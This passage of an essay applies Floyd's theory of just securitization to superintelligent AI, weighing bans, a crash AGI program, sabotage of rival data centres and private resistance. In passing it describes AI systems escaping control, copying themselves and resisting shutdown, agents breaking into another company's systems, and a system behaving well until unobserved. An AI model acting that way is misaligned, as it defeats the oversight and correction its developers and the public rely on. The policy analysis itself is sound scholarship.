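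Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), thinks that attempts to prevent such AI are futile and that governments should make critical infrastructure more resilient instead. She points out that a fire at a single electricity substation closed Heathrow Airport. Strengthening infrastructure is less harmful than using emergency powers, and it would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But protecting power grids and airports from attack addresses only part of the danger Browne describes, because a system that could outwit governments would have other ways to take control. Harkness's proposal is therefore a better argument for strengthening infrastructure now than for rejecting a ban.

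An international ban could also be ordinary or exceptional. Floyd discusses both kinds of regime for climate change. Her example of a binding treaty within ordinary politics is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Her emergency version would bind every member of the United Nations, work closely with the Security Council, and impose heavy sanctions on states that refused to comply. She says the two differ largely in how strict the rules are and how states enforce them.

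The ozone treaty succeeded partly because American chemical producers had already begun to phase out ozone-depleting substances and lobbied their government to act. The AI industry has not yet done anything equivalent. Out-Law expected Sanders's bill to make little progress given the Trump administration's support for AI development. If the United States refused to join a treaty, the treaty would probably fail, and so would sanctions, since few countries could sustain them against the United States. The emergency version passes the success test only if coercion would bring in states that persuasion could not.

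The draft's conduct rules are better than one might expect. The minister must consider whether less restrictive measures would be adequate before issuing an emergency direction, which is close to Floyd's necessity test, and inspectors may not enter private homes. But the draft also presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work has materially improved certain abilities of an AI system, such as hacking. This presumption makes it easier to convict people of a crime that carries a life sentence, which would conflict with Floyd's requirement to respect suspects' rights.

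### A crash program to build AGI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an American program modeled on the Manhattan Project to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). It asked Congress to fund the program, let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI companies, and give AI supplies top priority among defense orders. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up scientific research with AI rather than race to build AGI.

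Spending and contracts are ordinary politics, even on a huge scale. The program would become exceptional if, for example, the government seized private computing power, or put the military in charge and waived safety rules. Only protecting a democracy that a hostile state threatens to destroy would then count as a benefit; new industries and national prestige would not.

The expected harm is much larger, because the program would be building the technology that might escape control. If haste raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, most of them in other countries. Supporters can reply that a rival will build AGI anyway and that a careful democracy should build it first. This could make the expected benefit exceed the harm, but only if the program is careful, and a government that waives safety rules to save time weakens that argument.

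Less harmful alternatives to a crash program include better protection of American models against theft and limits on the export of advanced chips. The program would have to offer a better chance of saving the country than these do. Under Floyd's rule, it would also have to do less harm to the referent object (the thing being protected) than abandoning securitization would. It therefore seems unlikely to meet both conditions unless a hostile state is close to a decisive capability and no milder measure can stop it.

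### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd treats defending one's own networks and a very limited amount of hacking back as routine. Planting malware in a hostile state's computers is securitization by her standard, and so is an air strike.

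Escalation is the main danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike would cut the risk of extinction by one point, saving 80 million expected lives, but had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people. The expected loss would be 100 million lives, so the strike would be disproportionate. A threat with only a one in ten chance of leading to a strike would have an expected loss of 10 million, and might be proportionate. But threats deter only when rivals believe them, and each side could mistake the other's preparations for an attack.

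Floyd also holds that a lethal response to a non-lethal threat is unjust. Bombing a rival's data center would probably kill people who work there, so a state could not justly do it just to keep its lead in AI. Bombing might be justified if the rival's system threatened to kill people on a large scale. Even then, the measures should target only that threat, which is difficult when hospitals and banks use the same data center.

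A state that sabotages other states' AI programs while continuing its own may slow a rival down, but if its reason is that nobody can control such systems, its own program carries the same danger. The sabotage would be much more likely to succeed as part of an agreement under which the state also stopped its own program. Diplomacy is also an alternative, because people direct these programs and can negotiate. Sabotage is therefore the hardest of these proposals to justify.

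### When emergency measures become a duty

Floyd's "must cause", which turns permission to securitize into a duty, consists of just cause, right intention, macro-proportionality and last resort. Last resort means that the state has tried plausible, less harmful measures at least once and they have demonstrably failed. The state does not have to invent new measures or try existing ones one at a time, since a sensible policy usually combines several.

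The ordinary measures also need enough time to work. Floyd calls this period the "sufficient-time gap". It must be long enough for the measures to fail, but short enough that delay does not endanger people unnecessarily. She thinks no formula can set its length. For a dengue fever outbreak, it might be days or weeks, because doctors can count new infections.

Her climate change example is set in January 2037. In the previous year, climate change drove two violent conflicts in Africa and directly caused at least one epidemic, and together these killed 200,000 people. Even so, the gap could last 18 months or more. Ordinary measures fail if they do not cut carbon emissions enough to stabilize temperatures, and officials need data from many countries over a long period to rule out a temporary fall in emissions caused by an economic downturn.

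Ordinary measures on AI have barely begun. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the British government had yet to introduce a bill regulating the most advanced systems. Browne notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis. The government declined to support Sobel's bill, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to reconsider, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the bill's second reading was set for 13 November. Because Britain has not yet tried binding rules, it cannot say that they have failed, so on Floyd's account it has no duty to take emergency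 measures.

Failure is much harder to define for AI, which has no equivalent of a temperature record, and the first unmistakable failure could be a loss of control that nobody can reverse. Floyd's treatment of terrorism suggests an earlier measure. She judges ordinary policing to have failed if the number of attacks, including foiled ones, does not fall, and she explicitly rejects casualties as the measure. Near misses could serve the same purpose for AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to notice, according to Ahmed. If such incidents continued a year after strict testing rules took effect, that would be evidence of failure even without a catastrophe. The evidence would be imperfect, because a capable system might behave well until it no longer had to.

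Floyd also makes an exception for cases where trying other measures first is pointless. If ballistic missiles are already on their way, a government that can shoot them down must do so, because it is too late for diplomacy. She adds in a footnote that modeling can sometimes replace trial, as with research on vaccines. An AI system that was already copying itself onto other computers and resisting shutdown would probably fit the missile case. A forecast that such a system will exist in three years would not, because three years is long enough to pass and test a law. In cases between these two, experiments might show in advance that a safeguard would fail, and a government could then skip it.

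Floyd's theory allows a government to take emergency measures based on a forecast, before ordinary measures have failed, so irreversible harm is only a partial objection to the theory. But the theory also allows the government to wait, because it creates a duty to act only after ordinary measures have failed. If the first failure is likely to be fatal, that duty comes too late to help anyone. For such threats, it would make more sense for strong evidence from tests and near misses to create the duty.

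### Whether there is time to decide

The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that governments in an emergency would do any of this weighing. People who securitize say that delay is dangerous, but to meet Floyd's tests, they have to gather evidence and compare several possible futures. Loader argues that the demand for urgent action works against such reflection from the start.

Floyd considers this criticism substantial but thinks it applies only to some emergencies. In Britain, lockdown took legal effect two weeks after Boris Johnson first asked people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home. She also compares the ethics of securitization to the ethics of war. Governments often break the rules of war, but they usually seek approval from the Security Council or try hard to justify acting without it, which gives critics a standard to hold them to. She hopes that wider knowledge of her tests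 would have a similar effect.

Loader's objection has limited force for most decisions about AI. Parliaments have had years to consider the danger, and a treaty or a crash program takes months to arrange. Amodei's proposed wait between models would also give officials time to examine evidence. The objection is much stronger when a minister learns one evening that a system may be escaping. Officials would then have to have done most of the weighing beforehand, and ControlAI's draft would require them to write plans for such an event and rehearse them every six months.

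## Who may take emergency measures and when they must end

A minister, a campaign group, a company or the United Nations Security Council could act on a belief that AI endangers everyone. Floyd's eleven tests apply to all of them, because none of the tests restricts who may decide.

### Why Floyd leaves out authority and consent

In much of just war theory, only a legitimate authority, typically a state with an elected government, may decide to fight. Some theorists have loosened this requirement to "representative legitimacy", so that a rebel movement can qualify if it represents the people it fights for. Floyd drops both versions. The strict one would exclude the non-state groups that the Copenhagen School counts among securitizing actors. She thinks the looser one is superfluous because the just referent and right intention tests already guard against people using an emergency for their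 own benefit.

She treats consent similarly. Loader, whose field puts legitimacy at the center of questions about police power, finds it surprising that the audience has no say. Floyd answers, roughly, that the requirement to meet basic human needs serves the same purpose. In *The Duty to Secure*, she adds that theories of humanitarian intervention ask for the beneficiaries' consent mainly to excuse the rescuers if things go wrong and to keep out rescuers with political goals of their own. The requirement of right intention already serves the second purpose. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, West African governments asked for foreign help. Many local people denied that the virus was a threat, and some attacked the people enforcing the measures, but their lack of consent did not make the virus any less deadly.

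The replacement tests don't fully replace a rule about authority, which also settles whose judgment counts when honest people disagree. Requiring right intention rules out cynics, but not sincere people who are wrong. In *The Duty to Secure*, a review of Floyd's book of that name, Baciu (2024) asks from whose perspective a securitization is supposed to be just, and doubts that appealing to objective threats can settle the matter when politics is contested. This is a bigger problem for AI than for Ebola, because experts broadly agree about the virus.

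### Private resistance to AI development

Floyd, as quoted in Wolfendale's *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat*, allows non-state groups to "effectively defy the state" when it fails to protect people against an existential threat. Their methods can include secession, civil disobedience, sabotage and resistance. Floyd's examples include the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which confronts whaling ships, and Arizona Border Recon, which patrols the Mexican border. Groups with very different politics could therefore claim the same permission.

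The theory could in principle permit a private group to break the law to stop AI development, but several of its conditions would be hard to meet in practice. According to *Non-state Actors and the Obligation to Securitize* (2024), a chapter of *The Duty to Secure*, groups within a state may securitize only when that state fails in its duty to deliver security. Floyd's discussion of foreign intervention suggests that failure means more than weak policy. Guns kill about 32,000 Americans a year, and she thinks American efforts to prevent this are poor, but she counts the threat as addressed because many states have tightened their laws. People have a right to have a threat addressed, but not to a policy that works perfectly. If the same standard applies to private groups, a democracy that is testing AI models and debating new laws has probably not failed in its duty.

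The group would also need good evidence of the threat. Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, and even METR could offer only a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models. A group that acts on a frightening forecast without checking it is culpable by Floyd's standard, even if its members are sincere.

Unlawful action must then be more likely to succeed than lawful action. Lawful campaigning in Britain has already produced a bill and won the support of dozens of legislators. Disrupting one company would probably move its work to another, and could discredit the lawful campaign. But the group itself makes this comparison, and activists who have despaired of politics will put the chances of lawful action close to zero, so unlawful action will meet this requirement with almost any chance of success, however slim.

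Macro-proportionality also does little to restrain private groups. Wolfendale thinks they can usually satisfy it more easily than states, because they lack the power to restrict the freedom of millions. When the feared harm is extinction, nearly anything a small group could do seems minor by comparison. But the calculation should also include the likely backlash, such as a government crackdown on peaceful protest, and the risk that less careful groups will follow the example.

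Floyd's conduct rules are firmer, since the human rights they protect surely include the right to life. Her rule against answering non-lethal threats with lethal force protects AI researchers less than it seems to, because people who fear extinction regard the threat as lethal. But killing researchers would also fail the other tests. It would not remove the danger, since others would continue the work, and there are far less harmful ways to oppose that work.

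Violence against people therefore fails Floyd's tests outright, and sabotage fails them as long as lawful politics remains open. Peaceful civil disobedience is much easier to defend because it does little harm. If reasonable people would accept a sit-in even in normal times, it isn't an exceptional measure, so the tests don't apply to it.

These tests may be enough to guide one careful group, but not many groups applying them separately. Suppose that 100 groups judge the evidence independently, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that sabotage is justified. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting who may decide would lower that chance, which is a good reason to want an authority test.

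A rule that leaves harmful emergency measures to institutions that answer to the public seems better if it binds only people who can vote, campaign and go to court. If it bound everyone, it would condemn enslaved people who rose against a state that gave them no voice. Floyd's requirement that the state must first have failed comes close to this rule, but it leaves each group to decide whether the state has failed.

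### Who has to act when a threat crosses borders

Once the conditions for must cause are met, a just state has an overriding duty to protect its own people with emergency measures. Floyd bases this duty on the social contract, in which people accept the state's power in return for security. An unjust government has the same duty to its population. A state that cannot protect its people must ask for help. Floyd's example is Gabenia, an invented country with a dengue epidemic and no army to enforce curfews or exterminate mosquitoes.

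States owe less to people in other countries. They have a duty to help because all people have equal moral worth, but a state is excused if it lacks willing and able personnel, or if helping would make its own people insecure or leave them in serious financial trouble. It must also have tried its own ordinary measures first. Floyd thinks that if the other country's government objects, sending in forces would usually risk a war and so be disproportionate, which leaves remote measures such as sanctions.

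When several states could help, Floyd gives the first duty to whoever is morally to blame for the threat, followed by those who caused it or benefited from it, then friends, and finally anyone able to help. She imagines a rich state that dumps toxic waste in a poor one and ruins its water and fish stocks. The polluter must remedy the harm. It may start with ordinary measures, but it cannot refuse because of the burden as readily as a bystander could. If AI companies in the United States and China endangered the rest of the world, those two governments would be in a similar position. Their first duty to outsiders would be to regulate the companies properly.

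If they refused, a country such as Britain could not solve the problem with its own laws. ISRF's *Emergency Politics*, a research foundation's page about Floyd's project, points out that one state cannot adequately address many transnational threats. Britain's duty to act would be stronger than the duty it owes to outsiders, because a system that endangered everyone would endanger British people too. Floyd notes that Ebola blurred the line between insiders and outsiders in the same way, since it could have become a pandemic. But a state can have an overriding duty and still lack the means to fulfill it. British sanctions against the United States would greatly damage Britain and probably fail, so Britain's duty would mostly be to seek allies.

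Floyd (2024), in *Sub-systemic Collective State Actors and the Obligation to Securitize*, argues that NATO has an overriding duty to protect a member that asks for help. She thinks that Article 5, its mutual defense clause, is somewhat outdated because it requires an armed attack. Her version would require only an existential threat and macro-proportionality for collective political action. Emergency measures would become a duty only at the threshold she calls "must cause". An AI system could then qualify as an existential threat even if nobody had aimed it at anyone, but NATO would struggle to act if an American company owned the system.

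Floyd (2024), in *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize*, holds that the UN Security Council must act as a last resort when states and regional bodies fail, or when nobody else is responsible for protecting the people in danger. She reads the UN Charter as a social contract between the Council and the people of the world. The existing doctrine of the responsibility to protect covers atrocities such as genocide but leaves out threats that nobody intends, which would include a loss of control over AI. Her proposal would fill that gap in principle, but the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so the states most responsible for the danger could block action.

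### What would count as the end

Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, treats desecuritization as a time-limited process that people can identify and judge. Under her timing test, securitization should end when the threat has been neutralized. This is fairly easy to apply to an epidemic, because officials can declare it over when infections stop. But people cannot unlearn how to build dangerous AI, so a government could always say the threat remains.

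It makes more sense to treat the threat as neutralized, and end an AI emergency, when the probability of catastrophe is no longer "sufficiently high", which reverses the test for starting. If the probability had to reach zero, the emergency would never end. The judgment that it has fallen far enough could be supported by standard safety tests finding faults that independent evaluators had deliberately hidden in models, or by inspectors showing that they could detect the training of a dangerous system in time to stop it. A long fall in the number of near misses would also help, provided that monitoring had not weakened. A year without a catastrophe would prove little, because every year so far has passed without an AI takeover.

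The emergency measures might themselves keep the probability low. If the danger would return as soon as the government lifted them, the timing test seems to justify keeping them forever. But Floyd's necessity test requires the least harmful effective option. Emergency powers are therefore no longer necessary once ordinary licensing and inspection can contain the danger about as well, even though the knowledge survives. Chemists know how to make chemical weapons, for example, and states already rely on permanent laws and inspections to prevent their production.

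The timing test also covers related new threats. This creates another loophole, because a government could call every new model a related threat. The government should have to show each time that the new model meets the test of just cause.

Floyd's test of action would then require ministers to cancel emergency orders at once and announce the cancellation. Any soldiers or intelligence officers supervising AI companies would hand over to civilian regulators. For the long-term aim, she wants steps to repair the relationships that securitization has damaged. A government might return computing power it had seized, compensate companies that had broken no law, and reopen scientific exchanges with a rival state. An unjust securitization has to stop immediately, so a government that took emergency measures only to keep its lead in AI could not wait until it had won the race to end them.

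### Emergencies that become permanent

The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 suggests that governments may never reach this stage. Before the attacks, states could join counterterrorism treaties at their own pace, and few did. The Security Council now requires them to criminalize incitement to terrorism, set up biometric databases and make airlines collect passenger data. De Londras argues that the system has also drawn in bodies with no security role, such as UNESCO, and that there is "no turning back". The mandates of the UN's counterterrorism bodies are constantly renewed, which suggests that expiry dates offer little protection. A minister could likewise keep renewing the six-month emergency directions in ControlAI's draft bill.

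Floyd replies that ending this system would be politically difficult but not impossible. Security institutions depend on counterterrorism budgets, so governments might redirect these institutions to another real threat, though she doubts that this would be morally justifiable. Her doubt is well founded, because AI would be an obvious candidate and agencies looking for a new purpose would have a reason to exaggerate its danger. Ending one emergency would then mean starting another. In *The ethics of securitisation*, she asks whether terrorism or the response to it has done more harm to democracy.

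A reviewer of *The Duty to Secure* fears that a duty to securitize could lead to perpetual securitization. People value security so highly that it can outweigh almost any harm in the macro-proportionality test, including the harm of never ending the emergency measures. Securitization also harms some people much more than others. The reviewer cites evidence that French security measures after the Paris attacks of November 2015 fell hardest on Arab and Muslim residents. Emergency measures on AI might similarly put Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories under suspicion.

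The same reviewer asks how to stop emergency measures from becoming a new normal that reasonable people tolerate. This is a serious problem for Floyd, because her definition of an exceptional measure depends on what reasonable people would reject. Once they are used to a measure, it may no longer count as exceptional, so a government could escape her tests by keeping it in place long enough. She could avoid this by asking what people would have accepted before the emergency began.

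### Managing the risk under ordinary law

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather avoid the problem by keeping AI within conventional policymaking, where people can weigh safety against other goods. They think managing risk makes cooperation between states easier to sustain.

This approach suits a danger that cannot be eliminated. Roe cites Switzerland, which relies on large numbers of armed reservists to deter invasion, without trying to destroy potential invaders. Licensing, testing and inspection could similarly reduce the danger from AI, and normal politics could resume without anyone having to declare the danger over.

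But much of the counterterrorism system that de Londras criticizes also consists of ordinary rules. The advantage of ordinary law depends on whether people can challenge it. An AI regulator that publishes its decisions, faces appeals in court and has to justify its powers to a legislature every few years is much easier to challenge than a security committee that meets in private.

Loader similarly thinks that Floyd pays too little attention to democratic politics that can handle danger without emergency measures. Floyd agrees that institutions matter, and raises the possibility of turning her principles into law that courts could enforce. A judge might then require a minister to prove, at each renewal, that an emergency order against an AI company still met the tests.

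Ordinary risk management might still fail, and Floyd's theory would then permit or even require emergency measures. A regulator that had recorded incidents and test results for years would be much better able to recognize that failure than a government without such records.
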